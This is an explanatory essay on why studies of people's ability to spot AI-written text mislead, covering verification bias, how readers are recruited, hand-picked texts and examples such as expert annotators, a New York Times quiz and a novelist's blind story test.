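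The remedy is to check a random sample of the unsuspected texts too. Suppose the reader checks one in five, or 175 of the 875, and finds 61 AI texts, the expected number. Adding these to the 95 caught texts gives a hit rate of 95 out of 156, or 61%. That is still much too high, because the reader checked all the suspected texts but only a fifth of the others. The Begg and Greenes method, as described in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, estimates the numbers among the unchecked cases from the proportions among the checked ones. If 61 of the 175 checked texts are AI-written, then about 305 of all 875 should be. Together with the 95 caught texts, that makes 400 AI texts, so the hit rate is 95 out of 400, the correct 24%.

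The estimated hit rate is subject to chance. With 61 AI texts among the 175 checked, its 95% range is about 21% to 28%. If the reader had checked only 20 texts and found seven written by AI, the range would be about 16% to 38%.

This correction assumes that only the test result influenced which texts were checked. Choosing unsuspected texts at random meets that condition, but checking texts because of rumours about their authors does not, since those texts are probably more likely than others to be AI-written. If people check only the texts that seem most blatantly AI-written, even their precision will look better than it is.

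A more basic difficulty is that a reader, unlike a doctor who can order a biopsy, usually has no reliable way to find out who wrote a finished text.

### An exchange on LessWrong

In March 2026 the same argument came up on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Justis Mills (2026), an editor, advised people against publishing text that a language model had written for them. Mills gave two main reasons. The first is that clear writing is normally a sign of clear thinking, but AI can write clearly about a vague or stupid idea. The second is that AI prose is tedious, with too much framing and too many lists. Mills also made the factual claim that "If you use AI to write something, people will know." Mills limited this to people who are paying attention and aren't newcomers, and added that most of them would judge the writer for it.

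A commenter objected to the factual claim, arguing that someone who believes AI writing has certain tics will treat any text with those tics as further proof, even if a person wrote it. The same reader won't recognize a good AI text without the tics as AI, so it can't change their mind. It could do so only if they learned its origin after judging it, which seldom happens. The commenter concluded that blind tests are almost the only useful evidence.

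The commenter called the problem confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is part of the problem, but even a reader with no prior opinion would fail to count AI text they hadn't noticed.

The commenter compared this to an old debate about MP3s, which make audio files smaller by discarding some of the sound. Many people were sure they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed recordings, and with poor-quality MP3s they could. When they couldn't hear a difference, they assumed the recording was uncompressed, so their failures never counted against their belief. The comparison is a good one, but music lovers could test themselves more easily, by playing both versions of a song without knowing which was which. An AI text usually has no human-written version to compare it with.

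Mills first took the objection to be about whether AI prose is tedious, and replied that if someone's AI writing could fool a reader, the writer and the reader would both win. But Mills had seen a lot of bad AI text, at work and elsewhere, from people who evidently saw no problem with it. Mills compared the advice to a warning against cave diving, which the few real experts can ignore.

This is a reasonable defence of the advice. If bad AI text is common, a general warning may be worthwhile even if a lot of good AI text goes unnoticed. But it doesn't support the claim that people will know. The commenter made this point too, agreeing that there was plenty of bad AI writing but adding that nothing could count against the claim without a way to identify misses and false alarms.

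Mills guessed that attentive readers were getting better at recognising AI text faster than the text was becoming less distinctive. Mills admitted that the phrase "people who are paying attention" was a sleight of hand, and it does make the claim hard to test, since anyone who misses an AI text can be called inattentive. Mills also accepted that skilful users of AI might far outnumber careless ones, but strongly doubted it. The bad examples Mills had seen can't show which group is larger, because they would look much the same either way.

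Others in the discussion worried that human writing would be mistaken for AI text. One person had begun using long dashes around 2022, before hearing of language models, and another had set up a keyboard shortcut for them in 2015. Other commenters replied that strangers would probably take the dashes as a sign of AI and skim or skip their posts. A reader who skips a post after the first dash won't find out that a person wrote it.

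### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

Dibia looked for suspicions of AI writing in critical Amazon reviews (one to three stars) of 78 books in eight categories. Nobody had checked whether the suspicions were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and Dibia flagged reviews that scored at least 5 out of 10. Dibia also scored 50 of the reviews by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether to flag 49 of them.

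| Category | Critical reviews | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

The high rate for generative AI comes from only three books. Nine of the 13 flags were for one self-published title, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*.

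In flagged reviews, readers complained more about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (by 0.78) than in other critical reviews, and less about things like misleading titles and formatting (by 0.66). This pattern would be expected if readers mainly notice AI text when it is bad, but also if readers who dislike a book blame AI, whoever wrote it. The design makes a link between suspicion and dislike more likely to appear, because Dibia looked for suspicion only in critical reviews, which leaves out readers who suspected AI but enjoyed the book anyway.

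Some reviewers were clearly using "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. Two of them said that books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, were written by AI. Another suggested that a security guide was either AI "slop", badly edited, or written by someone whose first language wasn't English. All six flags in computer security were for certification exam guides, which are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives. Of the 36 flagged reviews that actually mentioned AI authorship, seven gave no evidence for it.

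A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews with strong complaints about shallow content, 13.0% of those for books in the three AI-related categories also mentioned a suspicion of AI, compared with 4.4% of those for gardening, history and self-help books. Reading about AI may make people more willing to call a text AI-written, which would be a change in response bias. But books about AI may also be more likely to contain AI text, in which case the extra suspicion would be justified.

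Other reviewers had better evidence. About half of the gardening flags rested on signs that took no skill at recognising AI prose, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or AI-generated pictures in a colouring book.

A language model can't have written a book that came out before such models were in use, so any accusation of AI authorship against such a book must be wrong. Subtracting Dibia's figures for books published since 2023 from the totals leaves 223 critical reviews of older books, of which two, about 1%, actually accuse the book of being AI-written. For the newer books, the scoring flagged 35 of 640 reviews, or 5.5%. This suggests that reviewers may be responding to something real. But the comparison is weak evidence, because some of the reviews of older books were written before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone would have thought of blaming AI.

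No one has confirmed which of the newer books were written by AI, and Dibia does not claim that any particular book was. The reviews therefore can't be used to determine how many AI-written books nobody suspected, or why self-published books attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers. Self-published books may contain more AI text, or readers may be more suspicious of them.

### How much feedback readers get

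The main objection to the toupee argument is that readers do get some feedback. Some writers admit to using AI, and others accidentally leave a prompt or part of a chatbot's reply in the text. Anyone can also paste a passage into detection software. *This Essay is 10% AI Generated* (Danco, 2026) describes the verdict "100% of this text is AI" as a new way of publicly shaming people for their posts.

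Such feedback can disprove the claim that AI text is always recognisable. A single confession about a text that the reader took for human writing is enough. The feedback is much less useful for estimating a hit rate, because the misses that come to light aren't a random sample of all misses. In the worked example, suppose that leftover prompts expose 10 of the 20 clumsy AI texts that the reader missed, and that writers confess to using AI for five of the 285 missed polished texts. The reader now knows of 110 AI texts, including the 95 they caught. Their hit rate seems to be 86%, when it is really 24%, and the AI texts they know about still average only 3.7 for quality.

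Writers may admit to using AI even less often than this. Dibia cites a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran detection software on 14,419 self-published works of genre fiction. Books with substantial amounts of detected AI text had taken top sales positions from books with none, and none of the books with substantial AI text carried a disclosure of AI use.

Detectors could reveal AI text that readers missed, but only if people ran them on texts they didn't suspect. Detectors can also make the same mistakes as readers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that they tend to flag fluent, formal human writing as AI, so if someone who takes polish as a sign of AI checks a careful human essay, the detector might confirm their false suspicion.

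People who often use chatbots also read a lot of text that they know is AI-written, whether or not they would have noticed it elsewhere. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested deliberately reading a lot of prose from an unfamiliar model and tracking how well one recognises it and whether one comes to dislike its habits. People probably learn useful signs from this kind of experience, since *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* found that frequent users were accurate detectors. But they still can't tell from it how much AI text they miss elsewhere, and a chatbot's replies to its own user may differ from what other people publish after careful prompting and editing.

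Seeing AI text without knowing its origin seems to help less. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes earlier work in which people's smartphone and social media use did not predict how well they detected AI text. It adds that seeing more of a mixture of human and AI content online does not improve detection and may make AI text seem more human.

Feedback can work much better when it covers every text, including the AI texts that readers mistook for human writing. Everyday feedback seldom reveals those mistakes. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), one group learned the right answer after every text and another had to wait until the end of the experiment. Immediate feedback improved people's accuracy and brought their confidence closer to their actual performance. Those without it made the most errors when they felt most confident. Participants had started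 with wrong ideas about AI text, including how rigid its style would be and how easy it would be to read. Jakesch and colleagues, however, found that immediate feedback made little difference with short personal profiles, so the benefit may depend on whether the texts contain signs that people can learn.

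## Which readers take part, and how well they detect AI text

Readers differ greatly in how well they detect AI text, so the average score in an experiment depends on who took part. Suppose 5% of adults can classify articles with 95% accuracy and everyone else manages 52%. A large random sample of adults would average 54%, while an experimenter who hired only from the skilled 5% would report 95%. Both results would be accurate for the readers tested, but they would support opposite conclusions about whether people can detect AI text. A small random sample can also mislead, because more than a third of random groups of 20 would contain none of the skilled readers.

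Studies rarely choose their readers at random. Universities recruit students who need course credit, online platforms recruit workers who earn more by finishing quickly, and newspaper quizzes attract readers who choose to take them. People who volunteer because AI writing interests them may be unusually good at spotting it, or just unusually confident in their ability to. Some participants leave early, and researchers discard the answers of others who don't seem to be paying attention.

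### Five expert readers

The best-known evidence that some people can detect AI text very well comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer. They took 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had AI models write 150 counterparts from the same titles and subtitles. Readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the articles in batches of 60, half human and half AI. Without being told which answers were right, they labeled each article "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining the decision.

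Five people judged the first batch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles. Four didn't use language models for writing, and they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and got 58 of the 60 articles right.

The researchers then looked for more readers like the fifth. They found ten native English speakers who often used language models, had edited AI-written text and had a professional background in writing or editing. To screen them, the researchers had each one judge five articles that had fooled at least three of the original five readers. Five of the ten got four or more right and went on to judge the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 90%. Those four and the original top scorer became the "experts".

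| First batch | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average confidence | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonexperts | 56.7% | 51.7% | 4.03 | 0.13 |
| Five experts | 92.7% | 4.0% | 4.39 | 3.20 |

The paper's text gives false-alarm rates of 52.5% for the nonexperts and 3.3% for the experts, slightly different from those in its table. With the text's rates, d′ would be 0.11 for the nonexperts and 3.29 for the experts, so the gap is very large either way. The nonexperts were nearly as confident as the experts, but they tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which particular words the models overused.

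The first batch was also used to choose the experts, so luck may have inflated their scores on it. The four later batches are better evidence because the same five readers judged new articles.

| AI articles written by | Experts' average hit rate | Experts' average false-alarm rate | Majority vote's hit rate | Annotator 3's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
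| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 16.7% |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 74.0% | 7.3% | 100% | 0% |

The drop in the last two batches comes almost entirely from one reader, Annotator 3, who took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author. OpenAI's o1-pro used all of them. Annotator 3 had caught every Claude article but caught only five of o1-pro's 30, and then none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with instructions for avoiding detection. Annotator 3 raised only one false alarm in those two batches, because they answered "human" to nearly everything. Without feedback, they could not tell that a method that had worked on three batches had stopped working.

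The other four experts still averaged 95% and 92.5% on the o1-pro batches. But one of them, Annotator 2, who had never used Claude, mislabeled 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-written.

The headline result, one mistake in 300 articles, comes from a majority vote of all five experts, which isn't available to a teacher or editor reading alone. Individually, the experts were right between 79% and 96% of the time. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, and these readers looked for different things. For example, only one noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural. If five readers each caught 87% of AI articles and made their mistakes independently, a majority would catch 98%.

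The paper's title also describes a larger group than the one that did so well. Russell and colleagues tried eleven people with the right background, including the first top scorer, and five became experts. Five others failed a short test of unusually hard articles and never judged the full batch, so nobody knows how they would have done on it. The remaining person passed the short test but missed the 90% mark. The main text mentions only the four successful recruits, and the screening is described in an appendix. Selecting readers this way is reasonable for the researchers' stated aim of finding the upper limit of human performance. The study shows that some people are excellent detectors, but it can't show what share of frequent users are.

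It also can't show exactly what made them good. Three of the four nonexperts also worked with text. One was a writer, one was a copywriter and tutor, and one did transcription and editing. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used language models every day. This suggests that neither professional writing nor daily AI use is enough without the other, but four people are too few to confirm this.

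### Specialists in nine languages

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Yuxia Wang and colleagues also aimed to find an upper limit, using readers even less like the general public. The 19 readers were students and postdoctoral researchers with expertise in language technology, and the six undergraduates among them had already spent one or two years researching the detection of machine text. Each reader judged texts in their native language, and their average accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages was 87.6%.

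Most of these tests were paired, so comparing the 87.6% directly with Russell's figure overstates how well these readers did. A reader who scores 87.6% in a paired test has a d′ of about 1.6 and, if unbiased, would score about 79% in a yes/no test. Some readers also saw labelled examples before they began.

Accuracy varied widely between datasets, from 100% for Russian news to 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% for tweets in Arabic dialects. Many of the datasets had only one reader each, so it is hard to separate the reader's skill from the difficulty of the texts. Where several people judged the same material, they did about equally well. Five readers of Chinese question-and-answer posts all scored 99% or 100%, perhaps because they had similar training.

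The specialists also made about 5,000 preference judgments, which split evenly between human and machine text. When they couldn't clearly identify the source, they strongly favoured the machine text. So even people who are good at recognising AI text don't always like it less, though general readers may have different tastes from people who study language models.

Wang and colleagues argue that if specialists struggle with some texts, the public will probably do worse. That is sensible, but the specialists' success with Russian news is little evidence of how well other Russian speakers would do.

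### Broader samples

Scores are much lower in samples that researchers didn't choose for skill. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 participants to judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by humans and half by AI. Participants were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". This accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 for a nearly unbiased reader. Accuracy varied with readers' personal characteristics, though not with their age.

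Kalashnikova and colleagues discarded 1,221 judgments, 13% of the total, after quality checks. Discarding careless answers tends to raise average accuracy, but here the effect was probably small. If the discarded judgments had all been guesses, including them would have lowered accuracy only from 59% to about 58%.

A group's average can also hide a minority of readers who detect AI text well. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2026), 69 translators each read three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT and one by a person, and rated how likely it was that AI had written each one. The average ratings were inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators distinguished the AI stories from the human one, a larger share than chance would explain.

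The 1,054 participants in Loth and colleagues' study gave human and machine news average scores only 0.04 standard deviations apart. But only about 2% of the texts supplied were human-written. If people judged texts in that proportion, just 46 of the 2,318 judgments were about human texts, and the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.25 to +0.33 standard deviations. That range rules out performance close to the experts', but not a weak ability to tell the texts apart.

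People who said they were familiar with fake news judged more accurately whether a human or a machine wrote each text, with a correlation of 0.35. But nearly every text was machine-written, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would be right most of the time. Familiarity with fake news may have made people better at telling the texts apart, or it may only have made them more suspicious.

People could also stop at different points, and they rated between 5 and 87 texts, with three quarters rating no more than 22. Average performance improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, which Loth and colleagues interpret as learning followed by fatigue. Dropout could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of a group are right 70% of the time and the other half are guessing, so the average is 60%. The average would rise without any learning if most of the guessers left, and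 it would fall without any fatigue if the good readers left. Comparing the same people's early and late answers would help separate these explanations.

The published numbers leave some doubt about whose answers the averages represent. If 1,054 people had each rated at least five texts, they would have made at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the number analysed.

### Why an overall average would not help

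Ramos reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can detect AI-generated text, images or voices, and the evidence was mixed. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants altogether, cast doubt on whether people could do better than chance. Six, with 916 participants, concluded that they could. The remaining seven were inconclusive.

Ramos did not combine the results into one estimate because the studies differed too much in their designs, media, participants and definitions of accuracy. Most of the studies also reported only the overall share of correct answers, not each participant's score, so an average of 57% could mean that all the readers were slightly better than chance, or that a few experts were mixed in with people who were guessing.

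A combined average would also depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Weighting by the number of readers would make 600 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers count 300 times as much as the two admissions raters who recognised nearly all the AI-written personal statements. Weighting each study equally would give those two raters the same influence as the 600 workers, and neither average would describe any real population.

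The review has its own selection problem. Its search found 22,541 records, and Ramos screened the 1,200 that the database ranked as most relevant, stopping after 100 in a row were unsuitable. The review's 30 studies do not include the experiment by Russell and colleagues, even though it appeared in 2025 and reports accuracy for each reader.

### Does frequent use of AI make people better detectors?

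Studies with larger samples have mostly found no link between using AI often and detecting AI text well. In one of them, the Czech experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* by Jiří Milička and colleagues, 254 participants judged pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. The participants' average age was 24, nearly all had a degree, and most came from a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and students. Those who received feedback after every pair were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who didn't. How often people used AI did not predict accuracy in either group.

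That question covered any use of AI, whereas the experts on Upwork used it for writing. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, analysed data from a January 2025 survey in which 390 Japanese adults said how often they used language models for writing, from never to almost every day. Frequency of use had no clear effect on accuracy either. Participants recognised 44% of the AI texts and 45% of the human ones, with "can't tell" answers counted as wrong.

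This was still a weak test of whether experts exist. Each person judged eight short comments on a government consultation, seven of them written by AI, so a high score could again reflect a tendency to suspect AI rather than skill. Eight texts are also too few to identify an expert. If all 390 people had tossed a coin for each text, about 14 of them would have got at least seven right. But reaching 90% on a batch of 60 articles by guessing is practically impossible.

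In some studies, readers with experience of language models did detect AI text better. Zaitsu and colleagues cite an essay contest at the medical journal *Stroke* in which reviewers who had used language models were better at telling human essays from AI ones. Frequent chatbot users also had a partial advantage in the paired test with GPT-5's answers, described earlier.

These findings are compatible if the kind of use matters more than the amount. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day reads plenty of AI text but has no reason to study its style, while an editor who corrects it for a living has to notice its patterns. People who are already sensitive to prose style may also be more likely to become editors. A better test would recruit many people who edit AI text, without screening them for ability, along with people who don't edit it, and have each person judge a balanced set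 of 60 or more texts.

### Newer models

Experiments with human readers lag behind model releases. The newest model the experts were tested on was o1-pro, and one of the five could not reliably recognise its text, so their near-perfect score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for some of its altered posts. Its readers had little success, and some were confidently wrong. They called 10.6% of the altered posts "definitely human", about twice the rate at which they called untouched posts "definitely AI". But a human text that a model has revised may be harder to recognise than an article a model wrote from scratch.

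AI text still contains enough information to identify it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models one document at a time, with no web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Revised texts were harder for models too. On a smaller sample, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 96.5% of entirely AI-written texts but only 81% of those in which AI had written or polished a person's ideas.

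So AI text usually differs from human writing even when readers fail to recognise it. Some of the signs can be put into words, since the models' explanations of their verdicts matched features that earlier researchers had found in AI writing. Desai and colleagues did not test whether ordinary readers could learn to use those signs.

### Reweighting a sample

When a sample doesn't match the population of interest, researchers can give some participants more weight than others. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

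In Loth and colleagues' study, 68% of participants were university-educated. If these graduates were right 60% of the time and everyone else 52%, the sample's average accuracy would be 57.4%. If 35% of the target population were university-educated, reweighting the sample to match would give each graduate a weight of 0.35/0.68, or 0.51, and each of the others 0.65/0.32, or 2.03. This would lower the average to 54.8%.

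The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on the people whose answers count double. Here, 1,000 weighted participants give an estimate about as precise as 667 unweighted ones.

Reweighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who took part are as good at detecting AI text as those who didn't. The correction for verification bias makes a similar assumption.

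Weighting a sample by demographics can fail to correct it when an unmeasured trait affects both how well people detect AI text and how willing they are to take part. Suppose that 10% of the population regularly edit AI text and are right 90% of the time, while everyone else is right 52% of the time. The true average is 55.8%. If the editors are five times as likely to volunteer, they make up 36% of the sample and raise its average to 65.6%. If editing AI text is also equally common among graduates and non-graduates, both groups in the sample average 65.6%, so weighting by education can't change the result. The sample could match the census on age, sex, education and region and still give an average about ten points too high. If the editors were concentrated among non-graduates and the weighting counted non-graduates' answers double, it would make the error worse.

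If the researchers had asked about editing, they could have weighted editors by 0.28 and everyone else by 1.4, which brings the average back to 55.8%. But they would also need to know that editors are 10% of the population, which a census doesn't usually record. They might have to estimate that share from a separate survey, which could also have a volunteering problem.

Weighting can't correct for groups that are missing from the sample. Wang and colleagues tested no ordinary readers, so no set of weights could turn their 87.6% into an estimate for the public. Inviting people from a known list, without mentioning AI in the invitation, would make skilled or suspicious readers less likely to select themselves and let researchers see how many people declined.

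## Which texts are chosen for the comparison

The choice of texts can reverse the result of a comparison, even if the readers are perfectly representative and AI's writing ability stays the same. Whoever sets up the comparison chooses the AI model, the prompt, the length and the number of attempts, and may show readers only the best attempt. They also decide whether the human texts come from famous novelists, working professionals or people paid a few euros for a quick poem.

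Two studies of poetry chose nearly opposite kinds of AI text. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) compared stanzas from Czech poems with continuations by a model whose system prompt was "You are a proficient Czech poet." The researchers wanted the kind of text that people mass-produce with little effort, and they warned that it did not represent the best AI could do. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) compared the work of established poets with poems by a model trained with feedback from human experts. Both samples are reasonable, but a finding about one may not apply to the other.

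### Picking the best attempt

A chatbot usually gives a different answer each time, so an experimenter can ask for ten texts and keep the best one. If the quality of the texts follows a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 94% of attempts.

Choosing the best of several AI texts has a large effect when readers compare it with a human one. Suppose AI and human texts are equally good on average and vary equally. If the best of ten AI texts is compared with one human text, each of the eleven texts is equally likely to be the best, so the human text wins only one time in eleven. The last column of the table is for the case where AI texts are one standard deviation worse on average.

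| AI attempts | Average advantage of the best one | Chance of beating a random human text, if AI is equally good on average | Chance if AI is one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 37% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% | 68% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 92% |

A model whose first attempts lose three out of four comparisons can win two out of three if someone picks the best of ten attempts.

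These figures assume that the person picking agrees completely with the readers about quality. If their judgments correlate at only 0.5, the advantage from picking the best of ten falls to 0.77 standard deviations. Someone who likes difficult poems might even pick ones that most readers like less than average.

Human texts are selected too, since writers discard drafts and editors reject most submissions. If both the human and the AI text are the best of ten, the comparison is even. Aharoni and colleagues picked the best answers only on the human side, which makes GPT-4's good ratings more impressive.

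*TPPoet* (2023) tested a model that writes Persian poetry. The researchers generated each poem five times and picked the best by hand, but drew the human couplets at random. Readers took the model's couplets for human 78% of the time, and the real human couplets 66% of the time. The researchers said they picked the best poem to eliminate the randomness of generation, but picking the best instead of a random one also gave the model a consistent advantage. They acknowledged that the random choice of human couplets was one reason the result might not show that the model's were better.

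### Hand-picked and random poems

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) directly tested the effect of picking which texts to compare. The study used GPT-2, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still useful.

In their first study, 30 people recruited online continued a poem from its first two lines, taking about 11 minutes for the whole task. GPT-2 continued poems from the same lines. The researchers drew the human poems at random from those that followed the rules, but chose GPT-2's poems themselves from those with a poetic feature such as rhyme or alliteration. Readers who didn't know which poem was which identified the human one 50.2% of the time, even though they could earn money for being right. They still preferred the human poem in 57% of comparisons.

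Köbis and Mossink recognised that this comparison favoured GPT-2, since the human writers were untrained and worked quickly. Their second study used poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and a larger version of GPT-2, which produced several continuations of each poem's opening lines. One group of readers saw the continuation that the two researchers had agreed was best, and another saw one drawn at random from the same set. Readers could detect the random poems but could not reliably detect the hand-picked ones.

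So the same model, given the same opening lines, passed or failed depending on whether a person had first selected from its output. The best GPT-2 poem was probably the most coherent one, which made it seem more human. Selecting the best output might not help a newer model, because some skilled readers treat polish as a sign of AI.

### Five pairs and 86,000 readers

On 9 March 2026, the *New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", as the political scientist John Tures recounts in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* Readers saw five pairs of short passages and chose the one they preferred from each pair. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI passages.

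The AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a part in choosing both sides. The *Times* asked it "to choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version in its own voice, in the words quoted by the blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?* A forum post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, lists the results for each pair:

| Source of the human passage | Share who preferred Claude's version |
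|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

Claude averaged 51% of the vote and was clearly ahead in only one pair. Without the Sagan passage, its average would be 48%. One day after the quiz appeared, Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* (2026) recorded majorities for Claude in four of the five pairs and an average of 58%, so later voters presumably liked Claude's versions less than early voters did.

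Having so many readers makes the result for each pair very precise. With 86,000 votes, the margin of error for one pair is about a third of a percentage point. But anyone who wants to know how Claude compares with good human writers in general also has to allow for the choice of pairs. The variance of the average share is roughly

σ²/k + 0.25/m

where σ is the standard deviation of the true shares between pairs, k is the number of pairs and m is the total number of judgments. More readers make only the second term smaller. In the quiz, σ is about 8 percentage points and k is 5, so the 95% range for the average is about 41% to 61%, and another million readers would hardly narrow it. A study with 100 pairs and only 100 judgments of each would have a margin of about two points, if its pairs varied as much as these.

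The five pairs were not a random sample of possible pairs, although even that range assumes they were. Claude might have chosen passages that it could easily match, or ones so famous that they were hard to beat. The passages were also fragments, so a few sentences that McCarthy wrote to fit into a long novel were compared with a few that Claude wrote to stand alone. FlowingData (2026) points out that such short passages don't require sustained coherence, and suggests that longer ones would probably favour human writers.

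Claude often wrote about a different subject, so the pairs don't isolate style either. For example, Bishop's passage describes catching a fish and Claude's describes burying an owl, and a reader might prefer one for its subject. The test was also not blind for everyone. mleddy notes that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of the passages at once.

Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" and says that people are wildly over-interpreting its results. The quiz does show that many *Times* readers who chose to take it liked some of Claude's paragraphs at least as much as paragraphs by celebrated authors. This is notable because the human paragraphs were much stronger than typical human writing, but it can't establish that readers prefer AI writing overall.

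Individual scores are even weaker evidence. Ludditus chose Claude's passage all five times, and the forum poster chose the human one all five times. If 86,000 people had chosen by coin toss, about 2,700 would have got each of those results. Detection quizzes this short have the same weakness. CJR, a journalism magazine, asked readers to tell the opening lines of five news stories from ChatGPT's versions. The average score across nearly 1,500 responses was about 60%, but one or two unusually easy items could account for that.

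### Eight stories about demons

For *So ... is AI writing any good?* (2025), the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog in August 2025 and asked readers whether each was AI-written and how good it was, on a scale of one to five stars. Four were by Lawrence and three other fantasy authors, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who had together sold about 15 million books. ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four. All the stories had to be about a demon, and Lawrence gave ChatGPT brief suggestions about tone or setting for variety. For one story, the prompt asked for little more than a modern setting and "a more literary style". Lawrence also had ChatGPT use swear words and long dashes in some stories, so that readers couldn't rely on them as clues to who wrote a story.

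In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (2025), Lawrence reported on a test in which people rated stories and voted on whether each was AI-written. About 3,000 people voted on the first story, and 1,129 rated the last one. The voters were right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided on two. The AI stories had a higher average rating than the human-written ones, and one of them received the highest rating.

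A sizeable majority of voters correctly thought Lawrence's own story was human, and a sizeable majority wrongly thought Wurts's was AI. An overall result can therefore be near chance even when voters share strong opinions about particular texts, and a different set of four authors might have produced a different score.

Eight stories are also too few to show that AI wrote better ones. Lawrence implied in a comment that a human story came second. If so, the best possible result for AI is first, third, fourth and fifth. If authorship made no difference, all 70 ways of dividing the eight places between four AI and four human stories would be equally likely, and seven of them are at least that good for AI when judged by the sum of the places. So even if AI did that well, there would be a 10% chance of a result at least as good by luck, however many people voted.

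Lawrence acknowledged that the test was not scientifically rigorous. The authors mostly write long series rather than very short stories, and they wrote their entries fairly quickly. Voters came to a novelist's blog by choice, and Lawrence thought that people who like novels tend to rate short stories lower.

Lawrence also chose the length because AI does best with very short fiction. Lawrence wanted to know whether there was any kind of fiction in which readers couldn't tell AI from accomplished authors, so it made sense to test the most likely kind. Lawrence expected humans to easily win a contest between 20,000-word novellas, and thought it would teach people very little. The results are therefore evidence about 350-word stories, and Lawrence didn't present them as evidence about novels.

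In a similar test two years earlier, with ChatGPT 4, the human authors had done better overall. The AI's improvement since then may be due to the newer model, but the authors and stories were also different. Lawrence could have measured progress more directly by including new stories from the old model in the second test.

### How writers filter AI text

Outside experiments, the person who picks the best attempt is usually the one who publishes it. Writers may ask a chatbot for several versions, edit one, or give up on the chatbot and write the text themselves. Readers see only the published result, so the unedited model output in a study may differ from the AI text they usually read.

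Tabach's experiment, which warned some writers about detection software, gives some evidence of this filtering. The twelve warned writers spent longer on average on each piece than the nine others, and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. Some of the warned writers ignored Claude and wrote a piece themselves, which none of the unwarned writers chose to do.

Most writers still pasted in Claude's text almost unchanged, whether or not they had been warned. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an exact copy of one of the chatbot's replies, the median piece scored 0.98 among unwarned writers and 0.95 among warned ones. These writers had nothing at stake, whereas a student who might fail a course would have a stronger reason to edit.

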